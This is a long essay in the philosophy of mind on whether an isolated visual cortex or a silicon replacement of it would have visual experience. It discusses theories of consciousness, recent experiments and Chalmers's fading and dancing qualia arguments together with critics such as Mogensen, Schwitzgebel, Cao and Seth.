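Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory offers the most support for the idea that an isolated visual cortex would have visual experience. When light reaches the eye, activity first sweeps forward through the visual areas, each of which picks out features such as edges or movement. Lamme holds that this forward sweep is unconscious, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, combining each feature with its surroundings. He regards this feedback within the visual cortex as necessary and sufficient for conscious vision. An isolated visual cortex contains both the earlier and the later areas, so on his theory it should see if given suitable input.

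The theory explains type 1 blindsight well. After removal of V1 in macaques, 20 to 30 per cent of the cells in later visual areas still respond to stimuli, so the forward sweep partly survives, but these areas can no longer send signals back to V1. The theory is less able to explain GY's feeling that something is there. Derrien and colleagues consider whether surviving loops through V2 could produce that feeling, but they find no evidence of such loops in these patients.

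Global workspace theory implies the opposite. Its supporters, including the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, hold that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, so that many systems can use it at once. A strong enough signal sets off what they call ignition, a sudden, widespread burst of activity, particularly in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. In their view, loops between visual areas can run without any experience if they don't connect to this wider network. An isolated visual cortex has nowhere to broadcast to, so it would process images unconsciously.

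Brain scans provide some support for the theory, because part of the frontal cortex is active in type 2 blindsight but not in type 1. This activity could be a sign of experience, but people who feel something also have something to judge and report, and the activity might come from the judging and reporting.

According to higher-order theories, a visual state is conscious only if the brain also represents the person as being in that state. To see a red tomato consciously, a brain needs both cells that represent the tomato and a further state that represents, roughly, that one is seeing something red. Many supporters place these further states in the prefrontal cortex, so they should expect an isolated visual cortex to have no experience. The theories don't require a frontal lobe, so a visual cortex that could represent its own states might have experience, but there is no particular reason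 to think that it represents them.

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) place experience mainly in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex, which covers parts of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes and includes much of the visual cortex. Tononi and Koch (2015) argue in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* that the pathways into and out of the cortex affect what people experience but contribute nothing to it directly. If so, cutting those pathways need not end experience. The visual cortex is smaller than the hot zone, but it would have its own cause-effect structure once separated from the rest of the brain. IIT implies that it would then have its own experience, even with no input, if the tissue remained highly integrated.

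### Two theories tested together

Experiments that favoured one of these theories over the others would be the best available guide to whether an isolated visual cortex sees anything. The largest attempt at this so far is by the Cogitate Consortium, which persuaded supporters of IIT and global workspace theory to agree in advance on which results would count against their theories. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Tononi, Koch and Dehaene are among the co-authors, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

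The 256 participants watched clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for half a second, one second or a second and a half, and showed its subject from the front or from one side. The participants looked for particular targets, so some kinds of picture were relevant to the task and others were not. This helped the researchers distinguish activity related to seeing from activity related to doing the task. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

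| What the team tested | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where information about the picture is | The back of the cortex should be enough. It was. | The prefrontal cortex should hold it too. It held the kind of picture, but not which individual face or object, and hardly any trace of which way it faced. |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the experience. This held for the kind of picture, but not for which way it faced. | A burst when the picture appears and another when it goes. The second burst was missing. |
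| Which areas become synchronised | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the experience lasts. They did so only briefly. | Visual and prefrontal areas, briefly. The agreed measure did not show this, but a further one did. |

The missing second burst is a problem for global workspace theory, because a viewer's experience changes when a picture vanishes, and the workspace should register that. The researchers found strong responses in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared, so their methods could detect activity there. But none of the 655 electrodes in that region showed the predicted pair of bursts. The prefrontal cortex also seemed to lack details that the participants could plainly see. Higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience face the same problem. It is less serious for versions in which the prefrontal cortex only makes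 content held elsewhere conscious.

IIT did slightly better on timing. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, and about half of those were mainly in early visual areas. Lamme's theory may also predict activity that lasts this long. But the picture and the experience lasted equally long, so the activity could have reflected the picture rather than the experience. The absence of lasting synchrony is more serious for IIT, because its supporters hold that connections within the cortex determine what is experienced. The study may have missed some synchrony, since only 12 electrodes in this test were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

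Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* interprets the results as showing that neither theory's central prediction held up fully, and notes that supporters of global workspace theory have published their own interpretation. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

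The study provides limited evidence about whether the tissue in the dish would experience anything. It tested claims about where and when the human brain produces experience, and supporters of either theory could revise those claims while keeping its central idea of integration or broadcasting. The participants also had whole brains, so finding that the back of the cortex carries detailed information about a face doesn't show that it would experience the face by itself.

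### Cortex that surgeons have disconnected

Large pieces of isolated human cortex exist. To treat severe epilepsy in some children, surgeons disconnect the diseased part of the cortex, sometimes a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. In this operation, called hemispherotomy, they leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere keeps the child conscious. In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini raised the possibility that such tissue is an "island of awareness", with experiences of its own, perhaps like dreams, that nobody outside could detect.

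Early brain scans did not settle whether a disconnected hemisphere is conscious. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) found that activity in different areas of the disconnected hemisphere still rose and fell together. A program trained to classify such patterns matched them to those of patients who show only minimal signs of consciousness. A later study of more patients found the same networks intact and reported this as a possible sign of an island of awareness. But networks like these can also persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma.

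Bayne, Seth and Massimini then joined a team that measured the tissue's electrical activity. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared scalp recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children, and the temporal, parietal and occipital cortex on one side in the other three. The smaller region includes the visual cortex and roughly corresponds to one side of IIT's hot zone, so the disconnected cortex in those three children is the closest known case to the tissue in the dish.

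After the operation, large slow waves appeared over the disconnected cortex while the children were awake. The team measured how steeply the signal's strength falls from slow rhythms to fast ones, because this fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. In all ten children, the fall became steeper on the disconnected side, reaching values typical of deep sleep, while the other hemisphere stayed close to normal wakefulness. The pattern was similar in the three children with the smaller disconnection, and it was still present up to three years after surgery.

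The researchers cautiously conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced. People woken from the deepest stage of sleep report no experience about 70 per cent of the time, but sometimes they do report one. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can miss a small patch of more wakeful activity. The tissue was also diseased before surgeons disconnected it, although the change after surgery was much larger than any earlier difference between the two sides.

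Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves to the loss of signals from below the cortex, including those from the brainstem that keep it awake, because the healthy hemisphere also lost its links with its partner but did not slow down. If they are right, disconnected cortex goes into something like sleep because it lacks these signals, and the tissue in the dish would probably do the same unless it received them as well as visual signals. These children's recordings can't show whether an isolated visual cortex would have experience while in a wakeful state.

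### On a bench and in a person

Much the same applies to a silicon replica. Supporters of global workspace theory would expect no experience in a replica on a bench, whatever it was made of, but they could expect normal sight if an identical device were inside someone's head and could pass its results to the frontal cortex. A supporter of recurrent processing theory who thinks organisation is enough would expect the device in the head to support experience, but would expect the same of the one on the bench only if it was in a state corresponding to wakefulness. Engineers would have to build that state in or supply the signals that maintain it.

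It is also unclear who would be seeing if the device on the bench had visual experience. If Lamme is right, there could be an experience of red that belongs to no one in the ordinary sense. This problem does not arise for a replica installed in a person, because the person is already there. If that person lost all visual experience while every signal in the brain stayed the same, the cause would have to be the silicon rather than missing connections.

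## Why do functionalists expect a chip replacement to preserve sight?

Functionalists expect a person with a perfect silicon visual cortex to go on seeing as before. They argue mainly from what such a person would think and say, and claim that any outcome other than normal sight is very hard to believe. The best-known example in this debate is an imaginary patient described by John Searle, who rejects functionalism and used the example to make a different point.

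### Searle's patient

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), asks readers to imagine that their brain is deteriorating and that they are slowly going blind. As a last resort, doctors plug silicon chips into the visual cortex, and to everyone's amazement normal vision returns. The brain goes on deteriorating and the doctors go on adding chips, until the skull contains nothing else. Searle describes three ways this could turn out:

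1. **Sight and behaviour both survive.** The patient sees, thinks and remembers as before, because the chips produce experience as well as behaviour.
2. **Experience shrinks but behaviour stays the same.** The doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind", but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Eventually no experience is left, and nobody outside can tell.
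3. **Experience survives but behaviour fails.** The patient can do less and less, and finally lies paralysed, listening to the doctors discuss whether to unplug the system.

The last outcome doesn't even require silicon. Searle points to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can leave people completely paralysed but fully conscious.

Searle wanted to show that a brain's power to produce experience is distinct from its power to produce behaviour, so that either could exist without the other. He presents all three outcomes as conceivable and doesn't predict the second. He thinks it "empirically absurd" that silicon alone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons, but he admits that nobody could establish this by thought alone. A functionalist can therefore accept that all three outcomes are conceivable. The dispute is over whether the laws of nature would allow the second outcome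 if the chips were exact copies.

In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff imagines a simpler case, in which surgeons replace one chunk of a brain with a gadget of wires and transistors that keeps exactly the same causal relations with the rest of the brain. The parts responsible for speech, behaviour and thought receive the same signals as before, so the person will speak, behave and think as they would have without the operation. If the chunk is the visual cortex, the patient will call a red object red and sincerely think that it looks red. All of this follows from the description of the gadget, but showing that the object really looks red to the patient takes a further argument. David Chalmers has offered two.

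### Fading qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, qualia. A functional isomorph with no experience at all would have "absent qualia". People who believe in such isomorphs usually give strange examples. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organised like a brain, and Searle imagined a system of water pipes. It seems absurd that either would have experiences, but Chalmers replies that it seems just as absurd that a hundred billion neurons should have them, and yet they do. He concludes that intuitions about strange systems can't settle the question, and tries to settle it by considering systems intermediate between a human being and a silicon copy.

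A university teaching handout, *fading dancing qualia*, reduces this argument to two premises and a conclusion: if absent qualia are possible, so are fading qualia; fading qualia are not possible; so absent qualia are not possible either. "Possible" here means allowed by the laws of nature. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could have no experience.
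2. Then there could be a chain of cases leading from the person to the isomorph, each with a few more chips in place of neurons and all with the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere along the chain, experience must either stop suddenly or fade gradually.
4. It is very implausible that it stops suddenly.
5. It is very implausible that it fades gradually.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

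The chain begins when a chip replaces a single neuron. Converters on the chip turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back into electrical and chemical signals for neighbouring cells. When surgeons replace a second neuron next to the first, the two chips can communicate digitally without converters between them. As the silicon region grows, chemical signalling remains only at its edges. If glia turn out to matter, chips replace them too. The chain ends with a system that has no neurons left, which Chalmers calls Robot.

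If experience stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron would end the whole visual scene. Swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth would switch the scene on and off. Chalmers thinks any particular stopping point would be arbitrary, and that the laws of nature contain no other jumps like this. In some systems, such as the weather, a tiny cause can have a huge effect, but he points out that the effect still passes through every value in between. If experience changed this way, it would still fade, only very fast.

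Sebastián and Martínez have defended a sudden stop with an example of this kind, which Mogensen describes. Let *H* be the vividness of a person's experience, and let *L* be a number that rises with the quantity of active neurons. Suppose vividness changes over time according to the equation:

rate of change of *H* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

As *L* falls, *H* can stay fairly high until *L* reaches −¼, where *H* is about 0.7. If *L* falls any further, *H* drops to its only remaining steady value, zero. A tiny loss of neurons can therefore end a fairly vivid experience. But Mogensen objects that *H* still moves continuously from 0.7 to zero, and that nobody has given a reason to think vividness follows an equation like this.

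To illustrate gradual fading, Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, halfway along the chain. Joe is at a basketball game with the fully human person from the start of the chain, whom Mogensen calls Dave. Dave sees bright red and yellow uniforms. Joe sees something like a faded pink, and many of the shades that Dave can tell apart look the same to him. Because Joe has the same organisation as Dave, he still exclaims about the vivid colours and, as far as his reasoning goes, believes what he says. Joe is therefore a conscious, reasonable person who is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

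Experience fades in ordinary life, for instance as people fall asleep. Chalmers points out that their abilities then change too, and they don't usually believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Similarly, a dog's colour experience is presumably poorer than a person's, but a dog is also worse at telling colours apart. But Joe can still distinguish every shade that Dave can. According to Chalmers, nothing we know about conscious beings suggests that they could be so completely mistaken about their own experience.

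Other writers sometimes present the replacement argument in a weaker form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which defends the opposite conclusion, describes it as an induction. In this version, replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so experience stays the same, and repeating this for every neuron means the silicon brain must be conscious too. The same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers avoids this mistake by allowing that many small changes could add up to a large one and relying on a separate reason for thinking that nobody could be in Joe's condition.

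### No room for a new belief

Unlike Joe, who wrongly believes that he sees vivid colours, the patient in Searle's second outcome correctly believes that they are going blind but cannot control their own speech. If this were possible, experience could fade without leaving a rational person mistaken about it.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support the new belief. Unless beliefs belong to a disembodied mind, a change in what someone believes must involve some change in how their brain works, and by hypothesis there isn't one. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the silicon, when they would have supported thoughts like "nice basketball game". They can't be supporting horror instead, and Searle surely doesn't think the silicon is supporting it.

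This reply is especially persuasive when only the visual cortex is silicon. The patient's other neurons are still alive and receive exactly the signals they would have received from living tissue. For the patient to think "I can't see", those neurons would have to support a different thought while doing exactly the same things, merely because the visual cortex was silicon.

The reply depends on the chips being exact. Searle says the chips in his second outcome duplicate the input-output functions of the nervous system as a whole, which leaves open what happens inside. A device that took over the patient's speech and disconnected that speech from the rest of the brain could produce the nightmare he describes. But it would change the brain's organisation, so it would not be a counterexample to Chalmers's claim. The outcome in which the patient is paralysed is not a counterexample either, because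 parts that no longer drive the muscles do not have the same effects as before.

Anton syndrome, also called blindness denial, raises a more awkward objection. Mogensen notes that people with this condition are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, yet insist that they can see. If they can be so wrong about their own sight, perhaps Joe can too. Chalmers answers that the patients' ability to form beliefs is damaged, so they might believe almost anything. They make up explanations for their mistakes, while Joe talks sensibly and draws reasonable conclusions. Chalmers therefore claims only that a rational person whose thinking is unimpaired can't be massively wrong about their experience.

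Block questions whether Joe is unimpaired. Joe's beliefs about his own experience are nearly all false, which sounds like a serious fault. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because Joe works exactly as a healthy person does, but this assumes that health depends only on organisation, and people who think the material matters have no reason to accept that. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs a firmer basis for his assumption, but would not be surprised if someone found one, because there is clearly something bizarre about Joe. Block's objection weakens the comparison with blindness denial. Chalmers can attribute Anton patients' mistakes to their damaged reasoning, but his opponents can just as easily attribute Joe's mistakes to the chips.

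### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, it shows only that a silicon isomorph has some experience. The isomorph might see blue where the original person sees red. The cases in between would then be people who see purplish colours, and none of them need be badly mistaken. They would still see vivid colours and all the differences between shades, though not quite the colours that Dave sees. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument to rule out such differences:

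1. Suppose that a person sees red and their silicon isomorph, in the same situation, sees blue.
2. Replace the person's brain in steps of 10 per cent. Ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue, so two neighbouring cases must have noticeably different experiences.
3. Take the silicon circuit that makes the difference between those two cases. Install a copy in the head of the one who lacks it, beside the matching living circuit, with a switch to choose between them.
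4. Flipping the switch will change that person's experience but not their functional organisation, so they will not notice any change.
5. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying attention would fail to notice such a change.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

Both circuits can constantly receive signals from the rest of the brain, but only the selected circuit sends signals back. While the living circuit is selected, the silicon one has no effect, and the person sees red. After the switch, the person is physically almost the same as their neighbour in the series, so they should see what the neighbour sees, perhaps blue. If someone flipped the switch repeatedly, the apple on the desk would look red, then blue, then red again. The person watching it would notice no change, because the two circuits send the same signals.

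The argument also applies to absent qualia, because at some point in the chain the switch would turn vivid colours into dull ones. Chalmers originally thought this was the stronger of his two arguments but now prefers the fading qualia argument, according to Mogensen.

The 10 per cent figure is a compromise. If the switch replaced half the brain, it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. If the steps were very small, a slight difference could go unnoticed. For example, dark red might turn into a slightly darker red through a series of shades too similar to tell apart. Chalmers points out that if colour experience depends mainly on one small area of the visual cortex, a single switch could make the whole change at once while leaving nearly all of the brain unchanged, avoiding this trade-off.

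He admits a few other gaps. Because circuits that run at very different speeds can't be swapped, the argument doesn't strictly rule out that speed affects colour experience. It also doesn't cover the edges of the visual field when someone isn't attending to them. He considers these exceptions too arbitrary to be attractive, which seems right, though someone who thinks visual experience requires living tissue doesn't need them.

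Chalmers also points out that the molecules in a neuron change constantly while it goes on doing the same job. If experience depends on more than that job, he argues, everyone's colour experience might already be changing without anyone noticing. He sees no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should matter when a change of molecules within a neuron doesn't. A biological naturalist can reply that a neuron stays alive as its molecules are replaced, whereas a chip is never alive. This makes the dividing line less than arbitrary, but it doesn't show that life matters to experience.

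### A blurred boundary

Mogensen tries to resist the fading argument without accepting that Dave's experience stops suddenly or that Dave is wrong about everything he sees. Mogensen starts from the view that experience is a certain kind of activity in brain tissue, as water is H₂O. As chips replace Dave's neurons, the pattern of activity stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity.

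He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether a bronze statue stands on the pedestal, but there is clearly never a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience of the game, though Joe definitely has no other experience, such as seeing faded pink. If so, nobody along the chain is both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about their experience.

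Mogensen numbers the systems from *X*₁ (Dave) to *X*ₙ (Robot) and calls Dave's experience *E*. On this view, the statement "*X*ᵢ has *E*" is true for the early systems, false for the late ones, and neither true nor false for those in the middle. No system definitely has *E* while the next one definitely lacks it, so *E* does not stop suddenly.

The statement "this system has *E*" can still become less true by degrees. On one theory of vagueness, there are many acceptable places to draw the line between a brain and something else, and a statement is truer the more of these lines make it true. Suppose the acceptable lines are spread evenly between 40 and 60 per cent silicon. At 45 per cent, three-quarters of them still count the system as a brain, so the statement is true to degree 0.75. Oddly, the theory still makes it true that *some* neuron marks the boundary, since every acceptable line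 falls at one, even though this isn't true of any particular neuron.

Other philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. They would have to accept that Dave's experience stops suddenly, and Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes don't get paler. Eventually a slightly lighter touch leaves no sentence at all. Perhaps the physical basis of experience could decay gradually in the same way, while the scene looked vivid until the experience stopped.

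All this requires experience to have borderline cases, unless vague words have hidden boundaries. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think experience has no borderline cases, so there is either something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Mogensen replies that conscious animals evolved from single cells by very small steps, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. He also points out that "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks experience is brain activity has a reason to expect borderline cases.

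His reply is hardest to apply to a visual cortex. Suppose the surgeons replace all the neurons that carry visual information and no others. Someone who thinks experience is brain activity might expect Joe to hear, feel and smell as before but have no visual experience. Joe would be a conscious, reasonable man who was blind but sure he could see, and Chalmers's argument would work against this view after all.

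Mogensen avoids this result by appealing to holism, the view that the parts of someone's experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the living tissue that handles sound doesn't produce an experience of sound by itself. Joe has either all of Dave's experience, including sight, or none, depending on whether the overall pattern, silicon included, still counts as brain activity. Ordinary blindness caused by brain damage is different because the rest of the brain then forms a pattern that contains no visual information, whereas Joe's silicon still contributes that information.

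This seems to concede that the functionalists are right about Searle's patient. Only about a quarter of the human cortex is mainly visual, so a brain with a silicon visual cortex would still consist largely of living neurons and would presumably still count as a brain. The patient would then see normally, even though an entirely silicon brain would have no experience under the theory. A biological naturalist could insist that a quarter is too much silicon, but would then have to accept that the operation might have taken away the patient's hearing and ability to feel pain as well as their sight.

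Holism is controversial too. If Victor Lamme is right that visual experience arises from recurrent processing within the visual cortex, a silicon replacement could remove sight and leave everything else intact. But theories like Lamme's also weaken Chalmers's arguments, because experience that arises locally in the visual cortex may not always be available for the person to judge or report. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers can't use the fading argument against biological theories, because Chalmers accepts a form of holism, with some reservations.

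### Would anyone notice?

Eric Schwitzgebel denies that it would be absurd for someone to be as mistaken as Joe. Suppose that people learn about their own experience through an introspective system near the front of the brain, which receives signals from the visual cortex at the back. If the visual cortex were changed so that it produced a quite different experience but sent the same signals forward, the introspective system would detect no difference, because its input would be the same. Schwitzgebel compares this to a brain in a vat, which receives perfect signals about a world that isn't there. A person's eyesight isn't poor just because it would fail in a vat, and the switch seems equally designed to defeat introspection.

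Schwitzgebel admits that this model is too simple. It also assumes that an experience and the person's awareness of having it are separate and occur in different places. Supporters of higher-order theories would reject that assumption, because they have no reason to think the experience has changed if the brain still represents the person as seeing red. The objection fits better with Lamme's theory.

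Schwitzgebel also argues that ordinary people make comparable mistakes. Some say they constantly experience a wide, detailed visual scene, along with sounds and the feeling of their feet in their shoes, while others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. He thinks this is a real disagreement about what human experience is like, in which case many people are badly wrong about their own. In experiments on change blindness, people miss large changes in what is in front of them, sometimes even when the person they are talking to is replaced during a brief interruption.

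These examples show that introspection is less reliable than Chalmers's argument suggests, but they are milder than Joe's case. Someone who misses a change in a picture can usually see it once it is pointed out, whereas Joe will never notice that his colours are dull, whatever anyone tells him. A defender of Chalmers can say that this permanent failure to notice one's own experience still seems very implausible, and that ordinary mistakes don't make it much more plausible.

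Schwitzgebel's other objection is harder to answer. Chalmers is trying to persuade people who suspect that chips can't support experience. They aren't persuaded when Robot says that it sees a vivid red, because a perfect copy of a person would say so whether or not it saw anything. Joe says the same thing for the same reasons, and he would still say it if his experience were fading. These sceptics could trust Joe over Robot only if they thought he was a better witness, and it isn't clear why he would be. He has some experience, but on their view the chips may have stopped his judgements from tracking it.

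Chalmers could answer that he is relying on a generalisation about every familiar case rather than on Joe's testimony. In those cases, conscious people who think clearly are roughly right about their experience. But all those people had brains made entirely of living cells. The evidence fits equally well with the rule that such people are generally right whatever their brains are made of and the rule that they are generally right when their brains are biological. Someone who already expects organisation to be what matters will find the first rule more natural, but a biological naturalist has no particular reason to prefer it.

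### Possibilities that are never used

Another difficulty is that a chip with the same functional organisation as the visual cortex has to match both what the living tissue does and what it would do in situations that never arise. If seeing green depends on organisation, it may depend partly on what the visual cortex would have done if the light had been red. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a tiny brain to show how strange this dependence could be.

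Their artificial subject has a light sensor, two input nodes that stand for the LGN, and a visual cortex of five identical neurons. Each neuron receives signals from three of the others. Green light switches on both input nodes, which makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on only one node, and only one neuron fires. The researchers recorded the voltage of every neuron while the light was green.

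They then attached a simulated voltage clamp, a standard laboratory device, to each neuron. The clamp continuously compares the neuron's voltage with a target and injects whatever current is needed to remove any difference. The targets were the recordings made under green light. When the researchers showed the subject a red light with the clamps on, the clamps supplied the missing input, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. Under a green light, the neurons were already at their target voltages, so the clamps injected no current and the neurons excited each other exactly as they would have without the clamps.

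Switching on the clamps still changed the system's organisation, because the cortex would now respond to every light as if it were green. If experience consists in carrying out the right computation, and that computation includes what would happen under other lights, then the clamps should alter or even remove the subject's experience of green, although they do nothing to any neuron while the green light is on. Gidon, Aru and Larkum find this paradoxical, and take it as a reason to doubt that computation produces experience. The simulation doesn't show whether five neurons experience anything, and they don't claim it does. They invite readers to substitute any larger network that seems a better candidate for experience.

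Functionalists would face a problem if they gave the obvious reply, that unused possibilities don't matter. Critics have argued that if those possibilities didn't matter, almost any object would count as carrying out any computation, since even a rock passes through a series of states that someone could label as the steps of a program. A recording would also count. The researchers describe another kind of replay, in which a device overwrites each neuron's voltage regardless of what its neighbours do. The activity is the same, but the neurons no longer affect each other. Few functionalists would want to say that the subject still sees green in this case.

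Chalmers's principle is less exposed to the paradox than the view that experience just is computation. He claims that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, which doesn't imply that systems with different organisations have different ones. He can therefore say that the subject still sees green with the clamps on, though he would need to explain which changes in organisation affect experience. A functionalist who says that the clamps alter the experience faces a problem much like the one Chalmers raises for others. If someone switched the clamps on and off while the subject looked at a steady green light, the subject's experience would change each time, but the subject couldn't notice because no neuron would behave differently.

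Neurons in a living brain are noisy and never respond in exactly the same way twice, so the clamps would have to keep correcting them to match the recording instead of doing nothing. But the corrections could be very small, and it would still be odd if a person's sight depended on whether the clamps were ready to make larger ones.

None of this counts directly against the chip replacement, because an exact silicon visual cortex would keep the unused possibilities as well as the activity. But a chip that matched the patient's visual cortex on every image the doctors showed, and would have responded differently to others, would not be a functional isomorph, so Chalmers's arguments would not apply to it.

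### What the arguments support

Chalmers offers his thought experiments as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He compares them to Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary cat physicists use to show what different interpretations of quantum mechanics imply. Every theory of consciousness has implications for Joe and the switch, some stranger than others. Someone who denies that chips can preserve sight can accept that a reasonable person might be permanently wrong about what they see, or can try Mogensen's appeal to vagueness and holism. Both positions are coherent, and Schwitzgebel's objections make the first easier to accept than Chalmers supposes. But both involve commitments that functionalists can avoid, which gives some support to the prediction that Searle's patient would see.

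That support applies to a visual cortex installed in a person, but much less to an isolated one. Chalmers's arguments depend on how implausible it is for a thinking person to be so mistaken about their own experience. An isolated visual cortex makes no judgements about its experience, even when it is living tissue. If it did have some experience, replacing its neurons with chips could make that experience fade without anyone being wrong about it.

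The chips must also do exactly what the neurons did. Chalmers's principle could be true even if silicon could never reproduce the brain's functional organization, so it doesn't help predict what would happen to a real patient with imperfect chips. The chips in his thought experiment convert chemical signals as well as electrical ones, but the electronic neuron in the lobster experiment didn't convert chemical signals. If living neurons do something in vision that chips can't, the replacement would change the signals that reach the rest of the patient's brain, and the patient might well notice and say so.

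## What might living tissue have that silicon lacks?

Biological naturalists have two reasons for doubting that a silicon visual cortex would see. The first is that silicon could never do everything living tissue does, so the chips in Searle's patient would send the wrong signals to the rest of the brain. The second is that the patient would have no visual experience even if the chips sent all the right signals. Most of the scientific evidence supports only the first reason, because how hard a neuron is to copy has no bearing on what a perfect copy would experience.

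Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, sorts biological naturalists in a similar way, though he considers an animal's general abilities, such as finding the edges of an object in a camera image. Some doubt that computers will ever match those abilities, while others think computers could match them and still lack experience. He places Searle in the second group and finds that other writers often move between the two.

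### Simulated storms

Searle pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. A program can calculate where rain will fall, but the computer running it contains only changing voltages, which can't wet anything. Searle thought that, in the same way, a program that calculates what neurons will do need not have their power to produce experience.

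This argument applies directly to simulations like the mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, in which a neuron's voltage is a stored number. The usual reply is that simulating some processes also carries them out. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, an online exchange, gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds. A good enough simulation of the visual cortex would see if seeing is like adding, but not if it is like rain.

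Searle's comparison doesn't establish whether a simulation would reproduce experience. Seth argues that a simulation is guaranteed to reproduce a thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computational functionalists think that the right computation is sufficient for experience. Some of them add that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person, but Seth answers that this assumes simulated people have experiences.

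A computer might have experience even if computational functionalism is false, as the online essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* points out. For example, the laws of nature might connect experience with some kind of electrical activity that occurs in both brains and chips.

The argument is weaker against a neuromorphic chip. In Boahen's silicon retina, real currents flow between physical parts that affect one another, so the chip does more than calculate what a retina would do. Seth thinks there is no sharp line between simulating a mechanism and building one. Engineers can copy more and more of a mechanism's physical causes, and if they copied all of them, they would have an identical piece of tissue.

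Searle doubted that silicon has the causal powers of neurons, but he didn't identify the powers that produce experience, so his argument gives no way to tell which chips would have them. Later biological naturalists have tried to be more specific.

### What neurons do besides firing

The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that probably nothing made of silicon could do exactly what a neuron does. In the usual thought experiment, each chip matches a neuron's inputs and outputs. This sounds manageable if the inputs and outputs are just electrical pulses, but Cao thinks they include a great deal more:

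- **Ion channels.** These are pores in the neuron's membrane. The charged atoms that flow through them control whether a pulse travels along the cell. Some branches of a neuron produce local pulses and release chemicals without much affecting the rest of the cell, so the part to copy may be a branch instead of a whole neuron.
- **Nitric oxide.** This gas passes straight through membranes, so it can reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released it.
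- **Glia.** Star-shaped glia called astrocytes help to regulate synapses. In fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response.
- **Blood flow.** Chemicals such as dopamine affect blood vessels as well as neurons, and changes in blood flow may in turn affect how neurons fire.

Neurons also change as they respond. Cao counts these changes among a neuron's outputs because they affect what the neuron does next. The changes matter to vision even over short periods, since cells adapt to what a person has been looking at.

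Seth, discussing Cao, uses nitric oxide to show how difficult some of this would be to copy. A silicon brain would have to detect the gas at an unmanageable number of places to respond to it as living tissue does. He also cites Chintaluri and Vogels, who found that some of a neuron's pulses may protect it from a build-up of harmful forms of oxygen. A chip doesn't need this protection, but other neurons respond to the pulses. To fire at the right times, the chip would therefore have to track the chemistry that the neuron it replaced would have had.

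Cao attributes this tangle to evolution, in which existing parts repeatedly took on new uses. Her argument is itself functionalist. She observes that the brain's colour has no function, yet probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, which would make a green brain impossible. Silicon might be ruled out in the same way, even if living tissue has no special power to produce experience.

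Chalmers can accept all this because his principle concerns only exact copies, and Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with it. Seth fairly objects that we can't learn much about the actual world by imagining chips that the laws of nature rule out. If Cao is right, Chalmers's principle gives no reason to expect a real silicon visual cortex to see.

But Cao's argument gives no reason to expect blindness either. A chip that differed slightly from the tissue it replaced might produce slightly different experience, or the same experience. Living brains also differ from one another and change with age and tiredness, without loss of sight.

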